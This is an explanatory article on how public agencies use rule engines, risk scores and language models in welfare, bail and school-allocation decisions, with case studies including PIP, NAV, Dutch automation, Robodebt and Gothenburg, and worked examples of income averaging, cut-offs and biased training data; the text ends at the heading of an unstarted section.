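# Human-machine interaction in government decision-making: how knowledge and judgement shift from officials to algorithmic systems

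## What officials know, and how machines enter their decisions

Human-machine interaction in government decision-making is the study of what happens when public officials use software to help decide cases or write policy, or leave a decision to it. The field covers benefit offices, child-protection services, immigration authorities, courts and ministries. Some of their software applies eligibility rules and some predicts how a case will turn out. The newest kind is the large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can summarise, draft, classify and answer questions. An official usually remains the named decision-maker, but the software or the people who built it now provide part of what that official once had to know or work out.

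Governments use such systems widely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 to the White House budget office, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to official figures in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of growth differ. The total is about double an official 2024 count of 1,757, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69 per cent and warns that agencies compile these inventories themselves, and do so inconsistently. Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen's *AI-augmented government transformation* (2025) reports that a European Commission observatory had identified 1,295 cases across Europe by 2024, with 40 per cent in operation. The US count includes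 both chatbots and predictive models, so it is a poor guide to how many decisions about people involve a machine.

### A disability claim from form to decision

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit that helps people with a long-term health condition or impairment pay the extra costs of living with it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *PIP assessment guide part 1*, written for the contractors who assess claimants, describes the stages a claim goes through.

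A claimant with arthritis may be able to dress herself on some mornings but not others. She applies, fills in a questionnaire about how her disability affects her, and sends whatever evidence she has. The file goes to a contractor, where a health professional reads it and works out what is missing. Even gathering the facts takes some skill. The guide warns that in complex cases the family doctor may know little and a specialist may know more, and it tells the health professional not to write routinely to everyone the claimant lists. The health professional also decides whether the papers are enough or whether to speak to the claimant by telephone, by video or in person.

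The health professional then has to interpret the facts. The assessment covers twelve activities, from preparing food to moving around, and each has a list of standard statements, called descriptors, that carry points. Citizens Advice's *How the DWP makes a decision on PIP claims* lists six for dressing, from being able to dress and undress unaided to not being able to do so at all. The health professional has to choose a single descriptor for each activity, taking account of how the claimant's condition varies and whether they can do the activity reliably.

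The report then goes to a case manager at the department, who considers whether the evidence supports each suggested descriptor and makes the decision. A claimant needs eight points for the standard rate and twelve for the enhanced rate, counted separately for daily living and mobility. The health professional must justify each piece of advice with evidence. This explanation matters if the claimant disagrees with the decision, because they can ask a different case manager to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

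Decisions depend heavily on what gets into the record. If the claimant wants to tell the health professional something in confidence, the guide requires the health professional to explain that it cannot be taken into account, because the case manager would have no access to it. The decision must then be made without information that the health professional has.

The guide dates from November 2024, and the route may change. The department is testing a new way of deciding PIP claims, called Evidence-led Decision Making, and may extend it in 2027, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). The minister said the department had not yet assessed its effect on reconsiderations and appeals.

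### Rules, facts, know-how and judgement

Several things go into a decision like this, and software can take over some of them far more easily than others. Knowledge of rules is the easiest for software to take over, because rules such as the one that eight points earn the standard rate are written down and anyone can look them up. Knowledge of the facts about this claimant comes from the questionnaire, the prescription list, a therapist's letter and whatever the health professional notices in the consultation.

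Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea in the 1960s, summed it up as knowing more than we can tell. An experienced assessor may sense that a claimant who answers "I manage" is leaving something out, without being able to say why. Judgement is settling a question that the rules and the facts leave open, such as whether patchy evidence supports one descriptor or the next one up.

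An organisation also holds knowledge that no single member of staff has. Its institutional knowledge is everything it can draw on to do its work, in people, files, routines and software. For PIP, that includes the guide, the scanned case files, the standard forms for requesting evidence from doctors, the habit of sending doubtful reports back for rework, and the experience of staff, which is lost when they leave.

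How much of this a machine can recover from the files is an open question. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that paired plans setting goals for a family with caseworkers' day-to-day notes. Language models helped to trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly pick out which notes bore on the family's goals, and they did worse on complex cases. The researchers attribute this to the discretionary decisions, grounded in social work practice, that the sorting requires. Later models may well sort the notes better, but somebody would still have to judge whether the sorting was right, and on the researchers' account that takes a caseworker's training.

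*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) summarises a review of research on tacit knowledge in which Hadjimichael and Tsoukas argue that automation makes such knowledge more relevant. They say professionals need a better grasp of context than before, because they now have to assess a machine's predictions as well as the case. The argument is persuasive where the only way to check an answer is to work through the case again, but less so where checking is much easier than deciding, as with adding up PIP points.

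### Discretion and the street-level official

Discretion is the freedom that law and policy leave an official to choose between outcomes in a case. Officials deciding PIP claims have fairly little, because the points fix the award, and they exercise most of it in choosing descriptors. A police officer deciding whether to make an arrest has much more.

The standard account of such work comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His conference paper on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), defined "street-level bureaucrats" as those who constantly deal with citizens, have considerable independence on the job, and can have a large effect on the people they deal with. The plainer term "street-level official" covers any public employee who decides individual cases, such as a benefits caseworker or a child-protection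 screener. PIP divides the role Lipsky described between a health professional, who meets the claimant, and a case manager, who makes the decision.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes officials who work with too little time and information, often under threat, while the public expects contradictory things of them. A big-city judge with tens of thousands of cases a year cannot get a full picture of each. So officials simplify and fall back on routines. The book's best-known conclusion is that these decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A welfare claimant, for example, experiences the law passed by the legislature through the routines of a crowded office.

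Lipsky gives three reasons why officials keep their discretion instead of working under tighter rules. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and others call for a response to the person, as when a court looks at the circumstances of an offence. Discretion also supports officials' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the official holds the key to their well-being, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate in the eyes of both. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in his day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

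His account of public housing in Boston counters any romantic view of officials' judgement. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, the city's housing authority told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked the rule and worried about their traditional clientele, the elderly, poor white tenants of the better projects. They stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and processed the rest routinely. Files went missing, housing managers failed to report vacancies to the central office, and the plan did not work.

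Those clerks used more discretion than the policy allowed, and a program that matched applicants to flats would have prevented some of this. It would also have removed discretion that a kinder clerk might have used to help a family in real trouble. Someone would still have had to decide what counts as an emergency and write that into the code. In a system-level bureaucracy, where software decides most cases, the software's designers hold the discretion that caseworkers once had. Lipsky thought in 1980 that society was not ready to abandon decisions about people "to machines and programmed formats".

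### Coded rules, predictive models and language models

The machines differ in where their knowledge comes from, and this largely determines who can inspect it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of AI system, which fall into three broader kinds.

With coded rules, people write the instructions. The benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and so would a program that added up PIP points and compared the total with the thresholds of eight and twelve. Someone who knows both the law and the code can compare them line by line, although thousands of interacting rules can be too much for anyone to follow. A rule can also be easy to read and still do harm that nobody reading it would notice. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after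 six months of continuous unemployment, and so may deny it to women on maternity leave.

A predictive model gets its rule from past cases. Designers choose an outcome to predict, and a statistical procedure finds which recorded facts have tended to go with it. The model often produces a risk score, a number or category that predicts the outcome for a new case. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a model simple enough for auditors to read the weight it gives to each factor. Even experts cannot do this with more complex models, such as deep neural networks, and have to test how the model behaves instead. Both kinds of model can learn only from what earlier officials recorded, and may reproduce the inequalities in those records.

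Large language models bring in knowledge from outside the agency. A technology company usually trains the model on text that the agency cannot fully inspect, and the agency then adapts it to its own task. This makes the model easy to adopt without enough testing. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to guide business owners through local regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the error to insufficient testing on the city's own subject matter. They also point out that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced that answer, which is a problem for agencies that want help explaining decisions. Developers are now connecting these models to databases and other software so that they can carry out a series of actions. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction.

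### From no algorithm to a dictated outcome

An agency can use the same model to inform an official's decision or to replace it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) arranges the possible uses along a spectrum with four steps.

At the first step, officials receive no information from an algorithm. PIP belongs here, according to the guide, because a health professional gives the advice on descriptors, although the department stores and moves the file by computer. At the second step, officials see a prediction and decide for themselves what to do about it. Before June 2011, for example, judges setting bail in Kentucky could see whether a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest or of missing court was low, moderate or high. At the third step, officials also receive a recommended action. From June 2011, Kentucky recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants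 at low or moderate risk, but judges kept the final say. At the fourth step, rules in the software determine the outcome. The state benefit platforms come closest to this, although caseworkers often review samples of the output before it becomes final.

Moving from the second step to the third requires a policy choice that data cannot make. Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or of rearrest. An agency that regards such misconduct as four times as bad as detention will favour release whenever the risk is below 25 per cent, so it will recommend releasing this defendant. An agency that regards it as ten times as bad will set the threshold at 10 per cent and recommend detention. The agencies accept the same prediction but disagree about how much a person's liberty is worth, a question that a judge given only the prediction would have had to settle case by case. Albright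 finds that the recommendation alone changed the decisions of Kentucky's judges.

A single agency can occupy several steps at once. SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* describes a predictive model that the US Social Security Administration uses to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. According to SSA staff instructions, the software scores a claim automatically when a field office passes it on for a disability decision, and an on-screen alert shows the claims representative if it qualifies for the fast track. The software selects claims for faster processing, but the disability decision remains separate.

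Language models that summarise files fit the spectrum less well, because a summary is neither a prediction nor a recommendation. A case manager who reads a summary instead of a sixty-page file still makes the decision, but the model has selected which facts the manager sees. Albright's steps describe who weighs a case, but machines can also be used earlier, when officials gather and interpret the facts, or later, when they explain the result.

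So for any system, at any step, one has to ask which part of knowing or judging leaves the official, where it goes, and who can still check it. The Department for Work and Pensions is currently testing a model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, another British benefit. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all decisions. The judgement of which claims look wrong, however, moves to the model. Staff can check the claims it selects, but errors in the claims it passes over will come to light only if someone also reviews a sample of those.

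## Putting rules into software

Writing a benefit rule as software is more than clerical work, because the legislature decides who should get what but leaves gaps in the law. Officials used to fill these gaps one case at a time. A program cannot run with a gap in it, so somebody has to fill each one in advance and for everybody.

### From statute to decision letter

Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) translated rules into software when it automated part of its work on a benefit for people who look after a sick child. For *Talking About Algorithms*, Geirbo and Røste (2023) interviewed five of the developers, product managers and caseworkers involved. The group is small, but their accounts show the translation step by step.

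Developers start with the legal text, finding every provision that bears on the benefit and putting the provisions in an order a computer can follow. One developer complained that a chapter of the National Insurance Act keeps referring to the chapter on sick leave, which a human reader can simply look up but which makes for poor code. The team also found provisions that cancelled each other out, so no program could apply both. A caseworker would have settled such a conflict for one family at a time, whereas a developer's choice applies to every family. Geirbo and Røste warn that developers may make such choices without knowing it and without leaving a trace for an auditor.

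The next step is interpretation, in which a loose phrase gets a fixed meaning. Norwegian carers can claim for cutting their working hours, but the developers found that the old system had no category for people without a job. It was unclear what a 20 per cent loss of work would mean for them. A caseworker could have found a sensible answer for one applicant, but the developers needed a general rule for the program.

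Designers then have to turn each legal concept into a data field. NAV's system collects information from sources such as the population register and tax records. A designer who needs "income" must choose between, say, last year's taxable income and last month's pay. A caseworker could have looked at both and asked the applicant which better reflected their situation.

Once the fields are in place, designers write the conditions. NAV's team built a "stopping point" for each formal requirement, checking for example whether the applicant applied in time, whether she has lived in Norway long enough, and whether there is information from a doctor. Someone must also decide whether a failed test leads to a rejection or to a referral to a person. Caseworkers used to read the whole application before deciding. Now the software determines where they can use discretion, and a developer said that some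 caseworkers no longer felt they owned the case.

Forms arrive with blanks and mistakes, so the program also needs default values to use when information is missing or wrong. A caseworker would have telephoned the parent instead. The first version of NAV's system gave staff no way to correct a faulty application, so the agency soon had to add a tool called Punch that let them enter the right information and override the system.

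Designers also write the standard paragraphs of the letter that goes out as the last step, so they choose which reasons the reader sees and what the reader can do next. According to Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), when the Netherlands automated its traffic fines, the notices left out the collection agency's telephone number because the agency was not supposed to deal with the public.

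### From street level to system level

That article, by two Dutch scholars of public administration, is the best-known account of how such choices add up and change an agency. Its first example is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once decided every application personally. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

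Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. Printed decisions required fixed categories, which required a standard assessment, which required a standard form. By the early 1980s officers did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail and completed the move to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer printed the decisions, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected.

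Ten years later, students were starting to enter their own data, and the clerks were disappearing too. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy. Its remaining staff would build and maintain the software, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. The government then moved these offences into administrative law and introduced a large computer system at the same time. A camera photographs the number plate, and software sends out a fixed fine. Under the old system a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing could pay less. The new law did not allow this. Officials therefore lost discretion partly because Parliament had rewritten the law in a form that suited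 the computers.

Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in this. Software does not take account of what an official might see out of the window, such as whether a student has a car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research which found that decisions became legally sounder when a computer system fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, so they wonder whether the half-automated office is the worst of the three arrangements.

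The article warns that a program with no room for special circumstances can be as arbitrary as a moody official. It also warns that designers now make policy without answering for it. The student finance designers, for example, coded a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court rejected. The article proposes that parliament review how designers translate rules into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people raise facts that the program ignores.

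The claim covers only large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, a limit that later writers sometimes forget. It leaves open whether similar changes will happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Software is well suited to laws with an if-then structure, but not to laws that list interests for an official to weigh.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* and found that the agencies had linked up in chains. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computers prepare a child benefit application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made the decision in 77 per cent of cases. Another agency then uses the result to prepare a claim for a means-tested supplement. Similarly, software settles about 90 per cent of 11 million annual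 tax returns, and each result also fixes a person's official income for other public bodies.

Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies reuse each other's data even when their definitions match only approximately. A definition that one office chose for its own purposes can therefore determine the outcome of a claim in another. Mistakes are also hard to undo. In some systems, staff could not delete a withdrawn decision once the computer had stored it as a code, and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

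The 2020 study also found that even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the program in either the tax or the child benefit system, both of which had grown over many years. This complicates the idea that designers now hold the discretion caseworkers once had. Designers made the choices, but there may no longer be anyone who can identify or change them.

Other specialists have gained influence. At the traffic fines agency, a small group of developers, housed apart from the main operation, proposes improvements to management. Data analysts look for patterns that suggest which tax returns to check. Managers or ministers must still approve the specialists' proposals, and the authors say that researchers know too little about how this relationship works. Caseworkers have not disappeared as completely as the 2002 article predicted. They still decide about a tenth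 of tax returns and decided nearly a quarter of child benefit cases, but mostly ones that the software set aside for them.

### Programmers as rule-makers

American agencies traditionally let the public see and comment on general rules, and give a person notice and a chance to be heard when deciding that person's case. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that benefits software both makes rules and decides cases, without either set of safeguards. Programmers, she writes, "routinely change the substance of rules" when they translate them into code, though they have no authority to make policy and the public cannot see the altered rule. A hearing also doesn't help much if nobody can reconstruct the decision, and the benefit systems of Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step.

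Citron also expects automation to affect policy before anyone writes code, because agencies will prefer rules that are easy to program. Her evidence is thin. She cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said technology specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The incentive is still plausible, and the Dutch speeding law is consistent with it.

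*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in American benefit systems more often to mistakes or inattention than to deliberate policy-making. An agency can catch many of these mistakes by running the program on cases where it already knows the right answer, but such tests do not help with deliberate changes. For example, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options that its risk assessment tool could recommend. The tool presumably worked as intended afterwards, and people can contest such a change only if they know about it and argue over it.

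Newer systems may not need programmers to translate rules into code. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, quotes a state agency's claim that its AI "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. If that is true, no programmer interpreted the statute and there is no record of how anyone read it, which makes the problem Citron describes harder to solve.

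At NAV, by contrast, developers found contradictions in the law because they had to write it as code. Caseworkers had presumably been resolving these quietly for years, perhaps not all in the same way. A developer who takes such a contradiction to the ministry can get it decided openly.

### Does software reduce officials' discretion?

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, contrasts two views of how technology affects frontline work. This section has so far followed the curtailment thesis, that officials lose whatever designers gain. The enablement thesis is that technology gives frontline staff and citizens more resources to act with. For instance, an official who can see a claimant's whole record on one screen may notice that the claimant qualifies for a benefit she never asked for.

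The Dutch histories and, on balance, the largest review support the view that software curtails discretion. Busch and Henriksen examined 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking, as more officials operate computers instead of meeting clients. They suggest that this strengthens ethical and democratic values but can weaken professional and relational ones. How far the scope shrinks depends partly on policy makers and on how professionalised the officials are, which gives some support to the opposing view that discretion survives.

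De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested directly whether automation reduces discretion, with mixed results. They surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of these, 82 used a system that generated a verdict from their observations, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Users felt they had slightly less discretion than non-users did (p = 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They also described a stricter style of enforcement, but their sense of having less discretion did not explain it. The survey is weak evidence for either side because it compared users with non-users at only one point in time, and its single question on discretion asked about the authority's intervention policy, not the software.

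Evidence for the rival view comes mostly from close studies of officials at work. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that a digital tool gave frontline workers more information about people's situations, but they used it only partly and preferred their traditional way of dealing with clients. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite research on inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their freedom, and a study by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that discretion had stayed with operational staff, where managers could no longer see it, rather than moving to the designers. An official who cannot change how the program calculates can still choose what to type in, much as Boston's housing clerks once coached favoured applicants on how to count as emergencies.

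The two sides mostly study different kinds of work. Where data come from registers and the law has an if-then form, it is hard to dispute that software curtails discretion, because most cases never reach an official. Where officials still gather the facts, they keep a good deal of discretion but use it at the start of the process. There is less evidence that technology increases officials' discretion than that they retain it.

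### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to apply a rule that was not in the law. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

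Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore spread the total evenly over the fortnights, a method called "income averaging".

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13, in which she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Because she earned nothing while claiming, she correctly received the full A$500 each fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, she would have been due only A$50 a fortnight (500 − 0.5 × 900), or A$650 in total. Averaging therefore produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

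A man who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming for the same 13 fortnights, would have the same annual total and would owe A$5,850. The tax figure is a reason to ask questions, but officials cannot use it alone to distinguish the two cases.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers asked those questions when they looked into mismatches between tax and benefit records, and they could obtain payslips from employers. Robodebt largely removed that step. It required people to explain the mismatch themselves, often years later, and used averaging if they did not. Averaging was therefore a default value, and it put the burden of proof on the person with the least access to the records.

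The commission, as quoted by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia, called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place". Adding a penalty was worse, because a penalty required compelling evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. Tribunal members then rejected the method in numerous individual appeals while the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. The Federal Court found the method unlawful in 2019. In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023),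 Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes a rushed launch, public servants eager to please ministers who wanted savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

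In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, The New Daily (2023) reports, though most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. It also decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Holmes thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, SBS reported. In September 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

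Robodebt's program divided correctly, and a clerk with a calculator would have got the same result, so the scheme is a poor example of computer error. Automation let the calculation be applied on a larger scale and removed the people whose job was to ask for a payslip.

### Gothenburg's school places

In the spring of 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg first used an algorithm to allocate school places, and it assigned hundreds of children to schools across a wide river from their homes. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was among those affected, describes the case in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). Swedish legal practice requires a city that ranks children by distance to use the walking or cycling route, but the program measured straight-line distance. About a hundred children from one central district received places across the river, a journey by tram, bus and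 boat.

Administrators had previously done this job with spreadsheets and would have known about the river, but nobody had put that knowledge into the distance field. A year later, the city's auditors reported that headteachers and software developers had warned about the straight-line measure, and that the school authority had ignored them. The auditors also found wrong addresses for some schools and too little weight given to parents' preferences. Staff had made only a few spot checks, and the person who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

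School places are scarce, so a child who wrongly gets one takes it from another child, who then displaces a third. The authority offered to move 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away, the limit in the city's rules, but this could not correct the other wrong placements. Most families could not tell whether their child's placement was an error, because they could not see what a correct program would have produced.

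Kronblad sued, asking the court to review the code and not just her son's place. The city replied that the system only supported human decisions, which mattered because Swedish law did not yet let municipalities automate them fully. The court required her to prove otherwise. She had asked repeatedly for the algorithm and never received it, and the court did not request it either. She lost, and two higher courts declined to hear her appeal, the second after she had submitted the auditors' report. Kronblad was a party to the case, but the auditors support the main facts of her account.

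### Avola

Avola, a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to assess claims for welfare benefits, leaves the decision to a caseworker. A contractor built it as a "rule engine", a program that applies written rules to the facts of a case. Legal experts check the rules. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups.

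The researchers described a hypothetical way Avola could fail. An out-of-date entry in a population register might lead it to advise against a valid claim, and a caseworker might go along with it, believing that a tool that merely applies the law cannot be biased. If staff then treat each complaint separately, nobody will notice that the same fault recurs. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

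The researchers found that the municipality did not track errors. Under error measures on its internal assessment form, staff had written that "it happens" but was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The contractor may have better figures. The municipality stresses in its public register that caseworkers have the final say, but no caseworkers took part in the study, so the researchers could not establish how often caseworkers disagree with Avola or what happens when they do.

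## Turning past cases into risk scores

Legal experts can check Avola's rules against the law, but a predictive model's rule comes from an agency's old files. To build one, an agency chooses an outcome to predict, assembles past cases, fits a model to them, sets a cut-off and decides what to show its staff. Officials' past judgements enter the model at several of these steps, and some of what officials know about claimants is left out.

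### Choosing what to predict

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit in 2025–26, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The department therefore has good reason to want help finding wrong payments. But payments can be wrong in several ways, and a model needs one definite outcome to predict.

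Fraud is one outcome a model could be trained to predict. The department counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects that the claimant meant to deceive it by giving inaccurate information or failing to report a change. If it believes the claimant had no such intention, it counts the overpayment as claimant error. So two people who failed to report the same rent from a lodger can end up in different categories because an official believed only one of them. A model trained to predict fraud is therefore trained partly on officials' beliefs about what claimants intended.

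The department and its auditor disagree even about whether some mistakes are claimants' or officials'. When people misreport income from another benefit that the department pays, it sometimes calls this claimant error, although its own records show the amount. The head of the National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018–19 and thinks the error is the department's.

The choice of outcome also affects who might benefit from the model. Across all the department's benefits, claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes. A model trained only on overpayments is not trained to identify these people. Unless the designers also predict amounts, the score reflects how likely an error is, not how large, so a claim that is probably wrong by £5 would score above one that might be wrong by £5,000.

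A model that predicts the chosen outcome well may still not achieve what the agency wants, because knowing who is at risk doesn't tell officials who would benefit from help. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that agencies usually judge such models by their accuracy on past data, yet some accurate models have failed to improve health, schooling or job prospects.

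### From old files to a score

Designers next need past cases with known results, in a form that a computer can compare. These are hard to assemble. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP still handles some benefits partly on paper, and that its computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant at once. At one service centre, staff could type an address in several formats, which made it harder to match two records of the same person. DWP told the auditors that Denmark has around 100 machine learning models to help tackle fraud, but that its government first spent three to four years getting its data in order.

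An agency with too few files may buy a model built on files from elsewhere. The model can then perform far worse than its seller reports. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Outside researchers found that it missed 67 per cent of patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

Much of what officials learn by talking to people never gets into the data. Suppose a benefits official asks a woman about £20,000 in her account, and she explains that it belongs to her mother, whose affairs she manages. The official checks this and closes the case. The database now contains a balance of £20,000 and the result "correct", but the explanation is recorded in a free-text note, if at all. A model fitted to the database can use the next claimant's balance to calculate a risk score, but it has no information about who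 owns the money.

Fitting the model means estimating how strongly each recorded fact was associated with the outcome. In logistic regression, a common method, each fact multiplies the odds of that outcome. Suppose one claim in five is wrong, so the odds of an error are 1 to 4. If self-employment doubles the odds, a self-employed claimant has odds of 2 to 4, or a 33 per cent chance of error. If a recent change of address multiplies the odds by another 1.5, they become 3 to 4, giving a risk score of 43 per cent. A change of address can raise the score because it was associated with errors in past cases, even if nobody believes that moving house makes people dishonest.

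### Setting a cut-off

A score has no effect until someone decides how high it must be before an official acts. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 20 per cent are wrong, and enough staff to review 10,000. If it picks claims at random, it will find about 2,000 errors. If it reviews the 10,000 with the highest scores instead, and 35 per cent of these are wrong, it will find 3,500.

This gain also benefits claimants, because reviewers now trouble 6,500 people with correct claims instead of 8,000. But most of the people the model flags have still done nothing wrong, and it misses 16,500 of the 20,000 errors.

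The agency could lower the cut-off and review another 10,000 claims. These claims have lower scores, so perhaps 25 per cent of them are wrong. The agency would find 2,500 more errors but also review 7,500 more people whose claims are correct. Whether this is worth doing depends on what a review costs the agency and how much it burdens a claimant, who has to find bank statements and worry about her rent. As with Kentucky's bail recommendations, data cannot settle how to weigh one against the other. In practice, the agency may set the cut-off according to how many reviewers it has.

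The agency's costs are easier to estimate than the burden on claimants, which appears in no budget. DWP paid a contractor about £42 million to review nearly 155,000 Universal Credit claims between September 2024 and March 2025, or roughly £270 each. At that price, finding each error in the invented example would cost about £1,350 with random selection and about £770 with the model.

### What staff see

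The last step is to decide which cases reach an official. DWP has used a model since 2022 to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for people who cannot wait for their first regular one. According to the National Audit Office, the model scores each request using data from past claims. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who looks at the evidence and decides.

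Caseworkers do not see the score. The department also mixes in a control group of other requests and does not tell caseworkers which requests the model picked. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. It also protects the model's future training data, which includes the results of these reviews. If caseworkers knew which requests had high scores, they might search those harder and find more wrong with them. The next version of the model would then be trained on results that partly reflected the extra scrutiny rather than differences between claimants.

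The design has a price, because a caseworker who does not know why a request arrived has no hint about where to look.

### Learning whom officials suspected

A proxy outcome is something an agency can measure that stands in for what it wants to know. Agencies want to know which claims are wrong, but their files show which claims officials found to be wrong, and officials can find errors only in the claims they check.

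Suppose a city has a northern and a southern district, each with 10,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Officials distrust the north, so they review 3,000 randomly chosen claims there and only 1,000 in the south. They find 600 errors in the north and 200 in the south. If the designers treat every unreviewed claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 6 per cent in the north and 2 per cent in the south. The model will score northern claims as three times as risky, though the true error rate is 20 per cent in both districts. Officials who follow the model will send still more reviewers north, and the errors they find there will seem to confirm it.

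Designers can avoid this particular mistake by using only the claims that officials reviewed. Both districts then show the true rate of 20 per cent. But this works only because officials chose at random within each district. If officials in the south had reviewed only claims about which a neighbour had tipped them off, they might have found errors in half of them. The model, which has no field for tip-offs, would then make the whole south look worse than the north. (Bail courts have a similar gap in their records, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.)

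Removing a sensitive field such as nationality does not solve the problem, because other fields may carry much of the same information. The most dependable remedy is to keep reviewing some cases at random, including ones with low scores. Agencies can be reluctant to do this because, in the short run, it uses staff time on claims that are less likely to be wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

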